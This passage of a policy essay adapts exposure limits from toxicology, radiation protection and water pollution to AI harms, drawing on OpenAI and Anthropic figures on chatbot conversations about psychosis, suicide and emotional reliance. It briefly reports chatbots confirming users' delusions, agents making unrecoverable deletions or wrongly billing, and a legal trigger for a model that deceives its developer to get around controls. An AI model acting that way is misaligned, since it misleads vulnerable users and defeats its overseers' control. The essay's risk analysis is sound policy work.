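In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts these groups at roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people a week, assuming 800 million weekly users. Some people fall into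 more than one group.

This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because people also experience psychosis and suicidal thoughts without chatbots. The relevant figure is how much more common these problems are among users than among similar people who don't use a chatbot, which OpenAI doesn't report. If chatbots do cause some of the distress, it would be the kind of standing harm that incident-reporting rules tend to miss, according to Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

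Weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure would be 0.07% of users if the same people show signs of psychosis every week, and about 3.6% if they are different people each time.

OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure, because even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will add about 1,000 false cases, more than the true total.

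In the Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) counted conversations rather than people, using Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe form was reality distortion, such as confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

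In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, not just that the conversation could lead to one. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, because people may act on bad advice and never mention it again.

The researchers based their finding that the problem is growing on a separate sample. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, since rates also went up within those topics. But the people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable, so the sample does not show that severe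 cases became more common in ordinary use.

Users also gave these conversations more approval than average. A company that relied on complaints to find such conversations would therefore miss many of them, and training models on user approval might make them more common.

Neither company's figures amount to a dose-response curve. OpenAI doesn't relate the signs of distress to how much each person uses ChatGPT, and Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next. We can't tell from either whether someone's hundredth conversation is riskier than their first.

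Some users are probably at much greater risk than others. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of AI psychosis cases at one large medical centre were in patients having their first episode of psychosis. To tell whether first-episode patients are especially susceptible, we would need to know what share of the centre's other psychosis patients were also in a first episode.

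### Personal and ambient exposure

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice. Ambient exposure comes from the AI around them, whether or not they use it. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have an insurance claim decided by AI, or wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked other patients first.

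They propose measuring five things about each individual:

- access: connection, devices and technical ability
- tool portfolio: which systems the person uses, and through which channels
- intensity: how often and how long, and whether use is rising or falling
- purpose: work, health, emotional support and so on
- dependency: how far the person relies on AI, and how acceptable that is in their circumstances

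This describes exposure better than hours alone. Purpose clearly matters, since Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software. Including dependency is more doubtful. Fang and colleagues treat it as an outcome, so a study that counts it as part of the dose will partly be using one measure of harm to predict another.

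Parikh and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that harm may not rise steadily with use, with benefits from moderate use and harm at the extremes. This would explain why some short trials find little harm while some studies of heavy users find more, though self-selection could produce the same pattern.

Ambient exposure makes it hard to find an unexposed comparison group. The people who gave up AI in the trial by Zhao and colleagues still lived among people who used it. Their abstinence also affected others. When one of them asked a colleague instead of a chatbot for help, the colleague gained a conversation too, but the trial did not measure the colleague's loneliness. A whole office giving up AI together could have quite a different effect from one person stopping alone.

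Using only company records also introduces bias. Parikh and colleagues compare it to studying smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Better-educated people tend to be healthier anyway, so a crude comparison of users and non-users could make AI look good for health.

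### The product keeps changing

Hygienists can combine studies of workers from different decades because benzene is the same today as it was in 1946, but a chatbot can change during a single study. OpenAI's figures for an update to GPT-5, its default model in autumn 2025, show how large such a change can be. The test scores are the share of replies to deliberately difficult conversations that met OpenAI's standards.

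| Area | Test score before | Test score after | Estimated fall in substandard replies in actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health emergencies | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 80% |

Suppose researchers had found that users could safely spend at most an hour a day with the earlier version, and that the harm depended on the number of substandard replies about emotional reliance. After the rate of such replies fell by 80%, users would need five hours to receive as many, so the old limit would be five times too strict. If a later update undid the improvement, a five-hour limit set for the better version would allow five times as much harm as intended.

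Evidence on this question goes out of date quickly because the models change. Fang and colleagues published their results for GPT-4o in March 2025. By October, clinicians had found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. Measurement methods change too, and OpenAI cautions that its future figures may not be comparable with these.

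Two people who each spend an hour with the same version of a chatbot may receive very different exposures, because it adapts its replies to each user. Li and colleagues point out that if a chatbot has memory, a mistaken assumption about someone can carry over from one session to the next.

One remedy would be to multiply hours of use by a weight for each version, much as radiation specialists give alpha particles more weight than gamma rays. The company would have to repeat the tests for every release. It would also need to know how test scores relate to harm, which nobody has yet established. The clinicians who judged OpenAI's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

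A limit based on lost time with other people might stay valid for longer, because an hour alone with a chatbot is time away from friends whether or not its replies have improved. The results from Zhao and colleagues make lost social time a plausible mechanism for harm, but they do not show that it is the main one.

Updates can themselves cause harm. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study of Replika, a companion app, in which users felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. Even a safer version may hurt people who were attached to the old one.

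### A study that could produce a curve

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression. Researchers would record their chatbot use for 12 months, using questionnaires and app logs, and see who became depressed. Twelve months is a more realistic period than four weeks, and the logs would not depend on memory. But the teenagers would still choose how much they used chatbots, and low mood may lead to heavier use well before a doctor diagnoses depression.

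A trial could randomise the dose instead. Researchers might recruit adults who already use chatbots for about two hours a day and cap their use at 0, 15, 30, 60 or 120 minutes a day across all products for a year. Nobody would have to increase their use, which avoids the main ethical objection. Five levels could also reveal a curve that falls and then rises, which a comparison of two groups can't.

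To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between any two groups, a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group. Adjusting for starting scores would reduce this to about 570 per group, or about 2,800 people across all groups, if scores a year apart had a correlation of 0.8. If the same share of people dropped out as in the Character.AI study, the trial would have to start with about 7,600.

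The company could release each update to a random half of the participants first, so that researchers could see whether it changed the curve. This would be more useful than freezing the chatbot for the year, because the resulting curve might describe a product that no longer existed. Researchers could also apply some of the caps to whole workplaces or groups of friends, to measure how one person's use affects others, and continue the survey after the caps ended to estimate half-lives.

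Questionnaires may not be enough to detect harm. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that sustained use could alter the emotional responses people rely on to notice that something is wrong. Asking friends and relatives might reveal changes that users miss. Researchers should also decide in advance which vulnerable groups to examine, because subgroup results found by searching the data afterwards are unreliable.

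Even a trial this large would be far too small to detect an effect on psychosis. If 0.07% of people in one group developed it and twice that share did in the other, detecting the difference would take about 34,000 people per group. Researchers would do better to start with patients who recently had a first episode and compare their chatbot logs with those of similar people who stayed well. They would need logs from before the symptoms began, since mania can make people talk more.

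## How is the number for a limit chosen?

Even with a good dose-response curve, somebody has to decide where on it to put the limit. For harms with a threshold, regulators usually find a dose that does no apparent harm to animals and divide it by a safety margin. For cancer, they usually decide how much added risk to accept and work back to the dose that would produce it. The resulting limit depends heavily on the safety margin or the level of risk they choose.

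### Dividing by ten

*Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) sets out the US Environmental Protection Agency's version of the first method. Researchers give groups of animals different daily doses and look for the highest one that causes no significant increase in harm compared with untreated animals. This is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). If a chemical does several kinds of harm, they use the kind with the lowest NOAEL, assuming that preventing it will prevent the rest.

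In a made-up example from EPA, rats receive 0, 1, 5 or 25 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day. At 25 mg/kg, they gain 20% less weight than untreated rats and develop enlarged, fatty livers. At 5 mg/kg, they gain 2% less weight and have raised liver enzymes, which EPA doesn't count as harm. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is therefore 5 mg/kg a day, though someone more worried about liver enzymes might have chosen 1 mg/kg.

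The next step is to divide by uncertainty factors. The usual ones are 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

5 / (10 × 10) = 0.05 mg/kg a day

This is the reference dose, a daily intake that is unlikely to harm people, including sensitive groups, over a lifetime. For an adult weighing 70 kg, it comes to 3.5 mg a day.

Weaker evidence adds more factors of 10 to the divisor. EPA's rats received the chemical for only 90 days, so the agency divides by a further 10. It then lowers the total divisor from 1,000 to 800 because the groups were unusually large, which gives a reference dose of 0.006 mg/kg. If the study had found no harmless dose, EPA would start from the 25 mg/kg that did harm, divide by another factor of 10, and get 0.003 mg/kg.

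Two toxicologists, Lehman and Fitzhugh, proposed the original factors in 1954, and EPA says the choice appears to have been "rather arbitrary". A 1983 analysis by Dourson and Stara gave the factors theoretical and, in some cases, experimental support. Some EPA scientists also point to the absence of widespread illness among people exposed at these levels. Other EPA scientists don't find that convincing, and it is weak evidence because a small rise in a common disease would be hard to notice. The factors of ten have held up as a rule of thumb, and EPA treats the resulting dose as uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten.

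The NOAEL has a worse problem, which is that a poor study tends to produce a higher NOAEL. Suppose a dose injures 5% of animals. A group of 10 has a 60% chance of containing no injured animals, while a group of 50 has only an 8% chance. A company that tested fewer animals would therefore be more likely to get a lenient limit.

The benchmark dose method corrects this. Researchers fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups and find the dose that causes a chosen amount of harm, such as fatty livers in an extra 10% of animals. They then use the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose. If the best estimate is 8 mg/kg, the lower end might be 6 for a large study and 3 for a small one, so weaker data now lead to a stricter limit. Slides from the Society for Risk Analysis (2020) list endorsements of the method from the World Health Organization, European agencies and others, going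 back to 1995. EPA still accepts either starting point, according to its *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet* (2023).

### Choosing an acceptable cancer risk

Regulators assume that most carcinogens have no harmless dose, so they base the limit on a slope factor, which is the added lifetime risk of cancer per mg/kg of daily intake. To be cautious, they use roughly the upper end of the confidence interval for this factor. The limit is the accepted risk divided by the slope factor.

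A limit depends on how much risk the regulator accepts, and toxicology can't settle how much that should be. Suppose the slope factor is 0.02, so that a daily intake of 1 mg/kg adds a 2% risk of cancer. If the regulator accepts a risk of 1 in a million, the limit is 0.000001/0.02 = 0.00005 mg/kg a day. If it accepts 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.05 mg/kg a day, a thousand times higher.

American agencies choose limits for workplace carcinogens in several different ways. OSHA says in *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) that it treats a risk of one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career as clearly significant. It does not necessarily consider lower risks acceptable, and it once suggested that a risk of about six in a million could be significant.

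NIOSH, the research agency, starts from a risk of one extra cancer case per 10,000 workers over the same 45 years. It calls this the minimum level of protection and encourages employers to go lower. In 1976 its guidelines recommended no detectable exposure to proven carcinogens, which made the limit depend on how sensitive the instruments were.

Pappas quotes David Richardson, who led the pooled study of nuclear workers, as saying that a career at the American radiation limit of 50 mSv a year would add about 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. That is 200 times OSHA's benchmark. It is also twice the 10% calculated earlier for 40 years at the limit, probably in part because the earlier figure counted only fatal cancers.

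Hardly any worker receives such doses, so the comparison shows the risk the limit allows more than the risk of the job. At 5% per sievert, a 1 in 1,000 risk of fatal cancer corresponds to 20 mSv over a career, or about 0.44 mSv a year. The typical nuclear power station worker receives less than that, at 0.18 mSv a year, while typical airline crew receive 3 mSv, nearly seven times the 0.44 mSv figure.

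### Benzene

OSHA's use of 1 in 1,000 comes from a lawsuit over benzene. In 1971 the agency adopted a limit of 10 ppm from an existing consensus standard, which aimed to prevent blood disorders other than cancer. By 1976 NIOSH considered it proven that benzene caused leukaemia. OSHA's policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit. Under that policy, it cut the benzene limit to 1 ppm in February 1978.

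The oil industry sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice Stevens, in the main opinion, held that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at 10 ppm probably posed a significant risk. OSHA had shown only that nobody could rule out a risk. OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

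Stevens declined to define "significant" but gave two examples. He said a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. OSHA took the second risk, which is a million times higher, as its benchmark. Stevens had said that the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could make cautious assumptions when the science was uncertain.

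A limit can look harmless if most people are exposed to far less than it allows. An industry witness had estimated that benzene would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years, which is at most 15 deaths over 45 years, or 1 in 2,000. That estimate was based on workers' actual exposures, and many already breathed much less than the 10 ppm limit, but the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires OSHA to protect someone who is regularly exposed for a whole working life.

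*Benzene and leukemia* (1987) provided better evidence by estimating total exposure for each worker in a group exposed to benzene on the job. Workers with less than 40 ppm-years (ppm multiplied by years of exposure) died of leukaemia at about the expected rate. The rate was about 3 times what was expected at 40 to 199 ppm-years, 12 times in the next band and 66 times in the highest. A 45-year career at 10 ppm would add up to 450 ppm-years, in the highest band, while the same career at 1 ppm would add up to 45, near the bottom of the second.

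OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) restored the 1 ppm limit. But according to Mirer (2016), in *More Lessons from Early Warnings*, OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm, ten times its benchmark. OSHA did not set a lower limit because it did not consider one feasible. Mirer, a former union safety director, remarks that if OSHA had chosen a different round number, 1 milligram per cubic metre, the limit would have been about three times as protective.

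The nine-year delay probably led to deaths. Researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine calculated in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. The range is wide because the underlying studies give different estimates of the risk. The calculation includes about 370 workers exposed above 10 ppm, whom the old limit should already have protected.

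### Why old limits stay in force

Feasibility can keep a limit high even when everyone accepts the science. American courts have held that a typical firm must be able to meet a new limit in most of its operations, and that the cost must not threaten the industry's existence. The accepted risk therefore depends partly on what the industry can afford. For hexavalent chromium, a metal compound, OSHA estimated that a limit of 5 micrograms per cubic metre would result in more than 10 cases of lung cancer per 1,000 workers.

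In 1989 OSHA tried to update its 1971 limits all at once. It lowered 212 limits and added 164 for substances it had not regulated before, and predicted that the changes would prevent 683 deaths a year. Companies and unions challenged only 23 of the limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all the changes. The court wanted separate findings on risk for each substance and on feasibility for each industry. It also objected that OSHA had not explained its safety factors, which were similar to the factors of ten that EPA routinely uses.

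OSHA then tried a smaller project. It picked 60 priority substances and narrowed them to 20, then to seven. It studied those seven for several years but issued no new limits. By 2014 it had limits for about 470 substances, while EPA's records listed 7,674 chemicals that companies made or imported in large quantities.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard between 1981 and 2010, and as long as 19 years. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) also notes that the law doesn't require OSHA to review old standards, whereas EPA must regularly review its standards for certain air pollutants. EPA officials said the requirement had helped them.

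An AI limit that took seven years to revise would outlast many versions of the system it governed. Giving each limit an expiry date would be safer, because someone would then have to justify keeping it.

### Safety margins for AI

Applying the same factors of ten to chatbots would produce absurdly low limits. Suppose a year-long trial finds no harm from 30 minutes of use a day. We might divide that by 10 because some users are more vulnerable, by 10 again because people may use chatbots for longer than a year, and by 10 again because the next version may be more harmful. The limit would then be 1.8 seconds a day. Large margins are easier to accept for a contaminant because eating it has no benefit. A chatbot limit has to account for the benefits of the conversations.

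Researchers could measure some of these factors instead of assuming them. For example, OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5 update imply that one version gave five times as many substandard replies about emotional reliance as the other. One update is not enough to establish a general factor, but it is a better basis than a tradition dating from 1954. Similar comparisons between vulnerable and average users could replace the factor of ten for human variation.

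For agents, an operator can estimate a cautious failure rate without any curve. If an agent completes n test tasks without an unrecoverable deletion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, that is 1 in 1,000. Suppose the operator will accept ten such deletions a year and assumes that real tasks may be ten times riskier than the tests. It can then allow

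10 / (0.001 × 10) = 1,000 tasks a year

Allowing a million tasks would take 3 million clean tests. As with a benchmark dose, less testing leads to a stricter limit. The second factor of ten is the weak point, because nobody knows how much riskier real work is than a test. An operator could start with a small number of real tasks and revise the factor as results come in. The U.S. Supreme Court's benzene opinion similarly suggested that OSHA could monitor workers exposed below the limit to check the assumptions behind it.

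Gomez and colleagues propose another starting point for standing harms, which is to measure how common a harm is now and respond if it rises abnormally. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. This method doesn't require identifying a safe level, but developers would first have to agree on definitions and collect data continuously. It also allows whatever harm exists when monitoring starts to continue. If a chatbot already makes 1% of its users more isolated, that harm would count as normal under a tolerance of 1%. Such tolerances are good for detecting increases in harm, but an operator would still need a separate target for reducing the baseline.

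### Who may accept the risk?

In the benzene case, Chief Justice Burger wrote that whether a risk is significant is a policy judgment for the Secretary of Labor, acting on authority from Congress. Justice Rehnquist thought Congress should have made the choice itself, but neither justice proposed leaving the decision to the companies that used benzene.

AI companies that set their own tolerances are deciding how much risk other people bear. An operator can reasonably accept a risk to its own money or files. Users can accept some risks too, if the company tells them what it knows and they can easily stop using the product. Someone whose insurer uses AI to decide claims may have had no say. American radiation rules allow workers fifty times the dose they allow the public, and a side-effect budget could likewise be much stricter for people who never chose to use the system.

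The level of risk we accept should also depend on how many people are exposed to it. One death in 1,000 among the 35,000 workers in the benzene case would be 35 deaths. Among 800 million chatbot users, it would be 800,000. Since a risk that seems tolerable in a factory could kill far more people in a popular app, a legislature would probably want to limit the total harm as well as the risk to each person.

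The Supreme Court also put the burden of proof on OSHA, though it noted that Congress had put that burden on industry in some other laws on toxic substances. For AI, the case for putting it on industry is strong. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most kinds of AI incident and have the least incentive to report it. A regulator that had to prove significant risk before acting would depend on those developers for the evidence.

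### California's numerical trigger

California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced AI models, already writes one tolerance into law. Its numerical threshold is "a single incident" that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion worth of property. The statute has other triggers, including one for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which requires no injury. But Gomez and colleagues found no provision for adding incidents together.

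The figures make sense for catastrophes, the law's main concern. They can't limit small harms, however often those occur. If an AI system caused 1,000 separate accidents and each seriously injured 50 people, 50,000 people would be hurt without any accident crossing the threshold. The billing agents described earlier, which wrongly took $10,000 a month, would need more than 8,000 years to take $1 billion, and even then the loss would not come from a single incident.

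Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both figures. They also examined the sexualised images of real people that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate as a moderate harm on its own, but when the researchers grouped the images by common cause, the case became serious enough to escalate under the framework they were testing.

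Lowering California's numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because even a threshold of five injuries would miss a system that injured one person every day. European rules for banks and other financial firms handle this better by requiring a firm to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. They also use much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or €100,000 in losses. A similar rule for AI would catch repeated failures at one company, but it could still miss a harm to which many companies' systems each contributed a little.

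## How is one limit shared among many sources?

A person can receive too much of something harmful even when every source stays within its own limit. If twelve sites may each give the same neighbour up to 0.1 mSv of radiation a year, the neighbour could receive 1.2 mSv, which is above the usual public limit of 1 mSv. Regulators of radiation, pesticides and water pollution therefore start from how much the person or river can tolerate and work back to what each source may contribute.

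### Dose constraints

The public limit of 1 mSv a year covers a person's total dose from all regulated sources, excluding natural background radiation and medical treatment. An operator controls only its own site, so regulators give it a dose constraint, a share of the limit to use when planning. A safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends constraints between 0.1 mSv and just under 1 mSv a year. The right figure depends on whether other sources nearby add to people's doses. Planners should assume they do for a city hospital, but need not for a uranium mine in a remote area. Under the guide, regulators should also allow for possible future sources, so that the first sites to open don't use up the whole limit.

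In England, *Radiological protection of people and the environment* sets constraints of 0.3 mSv for a new source and 0.5 mSv for a whole site. Three neighbouring sites could together expose someone to 1.5 mSv, which is above the 1 mSv limit. The constraints still work because few people live near three sites and most sites stay far below their constraints.

Dutch law was stricter, and allowed each site 0.1 mSv on the assumption that no more than ten sites would affect any one person, as Tanzi and de Blank (2014) explain in *NORM bulk and external radiation*. They also prove that direct radiation from several sites can't give anyone outside the fences more than the sum of the sites' limits. Radiation from a site weakens with distance, so nobody outside the fence receives more from that site than the highest dose at the fence. If three sites have limits of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.04 mSv, nobody outside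 the fences can receive more than 0.44 mSv. The proof fails on hilly ground, or where the air scatters radiation back down to the ground.

Exceeding a constraint, unlike exceeding a limit, does not break the law. The IAEA says the operator should investigate and, if necessary, make changes. This is reasonable because the neighbours may still receive well below 1 mSv when one site exceeds its constraint. But if several sites exceed their constraints at once, only someone who adds up the doses will notice whether the neighbours' total is above 1 mSv.

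British regulators add up the doses from different sources every year. According to *RIFE 30 Technical Summary, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2024* (2025), the most exposed person on the Cumbrian coast near the Sellafield nuclear site received about 0.20 mSv in 2024, mostly from eating seafood. About 0.18 mSv of this came from past discharges by a former phosphate plant at Whitehaven. Sellafield and a nearby waste repository contributed 0.018 mSv, so counting only current operators would have missed nine-tenths of the dose. Britain's Health Protection Agency recommended counting past controlled releases towards the limit.

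The share attributed to a source depends on who calculates it. Sellafield Ltd's *Environmental Performance Review* (2026) puts the company's contribution at 0.044 mSv, more than twice the regulators' figure. The company looked only at its own site, while the regulators looked at the person with the highest dose from all sources, who is probably not the person who receives the most from Sellafield.

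### Pesticides in food, water and the home

A child may eat traces of one pesticide on a tomato, drink another in well water and touch a third on the carpet. The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 made EPA consider these exposures together (Consumer Reports, 2013). EPA must consider every route by which people are exposed to a given pesticide (aggregate exposure). It must also assess as a group all pesticides that harm people through a common mechanism (cumulative risk assessment). The group must meet the law's standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", according to EPA's *Assessing Cumulative Risk*.

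EPA began with the organophosphates, insecticides that block an enzyme nerves need to switch off their signals. The *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006) converts the dose of each insecticide into an equivalent dose of methamidophos, based on how strongly each blocks the enzyme in rats' brains, much as toxicologists express dioxins as equivalent amounts of TCDD. It then adds up exposure from food, drinking water and the home over a rolling 21 days. That period is suitable because the enzyme loss builds up over three or four weeks of steady exposure and then levels off.

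In the last step, EPA compares people's exposure with the dose that blocks 10% of the enzyme in rats. It wants people's exposure to be at least 100 times smaller, the product of the usual two factors of ten. It builds any extra protection for children into each pesticide's potency.

Suppose that the 10% dose is 80 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, and that a child has these daily exposures:

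| Pesticide and route | Amount (micrograms per kg) | Relative potency | Methamidophos equivalent | Margin on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in food | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 200 |
| B, in food | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 400 |
| C, in water | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | 80 |

Each pesticide passes comfortably when assessed alone, but together they fail.

In the real assessment, the margin for food was 99 among children aged three to five, the most exposed group, and 300 among teenagers. Using only the newer food tests raised the children's margin to 103. EPA concluded that the risk was not a concern, but there was little room for another widely used organophosphate. Companies had already had to give up many household uses. EPA also identified the largest remaining contributors, such as methamidophos and acephate on beans, tomatoes and watermelons, so it knew where further cuts would help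 most.

EPA could do this because it had data that no single manufacturer held. Government laboratories tested the same food samples for several pesticides, and a survey recorded what more than 20,000 people ate on two days. Without those data, each company could have shown only that its own product was safe.

### Dividing up a river

The US Clean Water Act requires a pollution budget for waters that ordinary permits have failed to clean up. It is called a total maximum daily load (TMDL), and has three parts:

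total load = point-source shares + diffuse shares + margin of safety

Point sources are those that discharge through a pipe, such as factories and sewage works. Diffuse sources include rain running off fields and streets. The margin allows for errors in the estimates.

Suppose a river carries 20 billion litres of water a year and can tolerate 0.05 milligrams of phosphorus per litre. Ignoring any phosphorus that settles out, the limit is 1,000 kg a year. Sewage works now discharge 600 kg a year and farms lose 1,100 kg. After setting aside 100 kg as a safety margin, the regulator has 900 kg to divide. It might give the sewage works 150 kg, a cut of 75%, and the farms 750 kg, a cut of 32%.

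If the sewage works comply and the farms change nothing, the river receives 1,250 kg, which is still 25% over the limit. Even closing the sewage works wouldn't be enough, because the farms alone exceed the limit.

This is roughly what has happened. The law requires sewage works to obtain permits with enforceable limits, but it mostly relies on farmers to cut runoff voluntarily. In a 2013 report by the US Government Accountability Office, state officials said that 83% of long-established budgets had met their targets for point sources, but only 20% had done so for diffuse sources. In Chesapeake Bay, which has the best-known of these budgets, sewage works met their 2025 targets about a decade early, but the region as a whole missed the deadline for nitrogen and phosphorus, largely because of runoff.

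A regulator may be tempted to relax the permits for sewage works because farmers have promised to cut their own pollution further. If the farmers don't keep that promise, the river will stay polluted even though the planned shares add up to no more than the limit.

### Collective dose

Radiation specialists also measure collective dose, the sum of individual doses across a whole population, in person-sieverts. It is useful for planning work. For example, ten workers might repair a reactor at 8 mSv each, or thirty might share the job at 4 mSv each. Sharing halves the highest individual dose but raises the collective dose from 0.08 to 0.12 person-sieverts, perhaps because each added worker spends time getting in and out.

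Multiplying collective dose by the risk per sievert can give a misleading prediction of deaths. In the early 2000s, fallout from old nuclear weapons tests gave the world's population about 30,000 person-sieverts a year, or roughly 0.005 mSv each. At 5% per sievert, the predicted toll would be 1,500 deaths a year.

ICRP warns against using this calculation to add up tiny doses across very large populations, because the biological and statistical uncertainties are too great. Long periods make the problem worse. If a long-lived substance gave 8 billion people 0.001 mSv a year for 10,000 years, the calculation would predict 4 million deaths. Counting only the first 500 years, the cut-off that the Health Protection Agency recommends for comparing ways to dispose of waste, would give 200,000. Both figures assume that the population stays the same and cancer treatment does not improve.

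Critics also point out that a hundred aspirins may kill one person who takes them all, but are unlikely to kill anyone if a hundred people take one each. This is true of aspirin because the body can handle a small dose. The argument over LNT is about whether it is also true of radiation, so the comparison can't settle that argument.

If analysts refuse to add up tiny doses, decision-makers may treat the harm as zero. But if there is a 50% chance that LNT is right about fallout and a 50% chance that such small doses are harmless, the expected toll is 750 deaths a year. When the toll is this uncertain, it is better to give a wide range that includes zero than to leave the deaths out.

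The Health Protection Agency agrees that multiplying the full collective dose by a risk factor is misleading, but thinks estimated health effects could show, for example, whether a situation deserves a detailed study. It also prefers to break the total down by region and population group.

ICRP recommends reporting separately on people with very different doses, so that a few high doses aren't hidden among many tiny ones. The agency objects that this is often impossible for the public, since nobody knows exactly where everyone's food comes from. It would be easier for an AI company, at least for its own users, because its logs could show how many people used a chatbot for ten minutes a day and how many for five hours.

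### Protecting each person and limiting the total

A limit on each person's dose doesn't limit the harm to a population. In the 1960s, ICRP recommended a limit of 0.5 rem a year for an individual member of the public and a separate limit of 5 rem over 30 years on the population's genetic dose. If everyone had received the individual limit for 30 years, the population's dose would have been 15 rem, three times what ICRP allowed.

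The rules for exempting trivial sources have changed in a similar way. The current international standards let regulators exempt a source that gives nobody more than about 0.01 mSv a year. The 1996 version also required either a collective dose of no more than about 1 person-sievert or evidence that exemption was the best option. A product that gave 0.01 mSv a year to each of 10 million people would pass the individual test, but its collective dose would be 100 person-sieverts a year. LNT would predict five deaths from each year of use.

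AI deployments can likewise pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a country limits unwanted calls from AI agents to 30 minutes a year per person and 100,000 hours a year in total for each company. One company's agents waste one minute each for 60 million people. That is far below the personal limit, but the total is a million hours, ten times the company limit. Another company's agents call 100 people for ten hours each. The total is only 1,000 hours, but each person has received twenty times the personal limit.

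A million hours lost one minute at a time may be less serious than the total makes it seem, as with the aspirins. But a company shouldn't be allowed to assume this just because each loss is small. The total matters especially where everyone depends on the same thing, such as trustworthy search results.

### Who could keep the account for AI?

Someone who spends 50 minutes a day on each of four chatbots would comply with four separate one-hour limits while using chatbots for three hours and twenty minutes. No chatbot company can see the total. Population surveys can show that many people use several chatbots, but they can't be used to hold any one person to a total of one hour.

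The user's phone or computer could keep a running total. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, software on people's devices blocked more than thirty AI assistants, so counting minutes across them should be feasible. Keeping the total on the device would also keep a sensitive record away from the companies. But the total would miss use on a work computer or a friend's phone, and an adult could switch the software off.

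A central register could cover every device. In Britain, a person who registers once with the GAMSTOP scheme is excluded from all licensed online gambling sites. But GAMSTOP only has to record that the person wants to be excluded. A time limit would require every chatbot company to keep reporting how long each person had used its product, and many users would reasonably worry more about that reporting than about the chatbots.

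China's 2021 gaming rules limit minors' total playing time without anyone having to add it up across games. Minors may play online only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Every game is open to them for the same hour, so switching games doesn't give them more time. Minors can still get around the rule by borrowing adult accounts, and a similar rule would be too crude for chatbots, which children may need for homework at other times.

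For agents that buy and sell, the marketplace is often the best place to keep the account. If the fifty purchasing agents in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's example belonged to fifty companies instead of one, no company could see the surge coming, but a marketplace that received all the orders could delay some of them. American stock exchanges already halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, without first working out whose orders caused the fall. Relying on the marketplace works less well if the agents are spread across many marketplaces.

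A shared information environment is the hardest case. Officials can list most of the farms and pipes that affect a river because it has a catchment, but AI exposure has no such boundary. Parikh and colleagues note that one model update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live. They add that algorithms learn from what people do and adjust what others see, so users can also contribute to one another's exposure.

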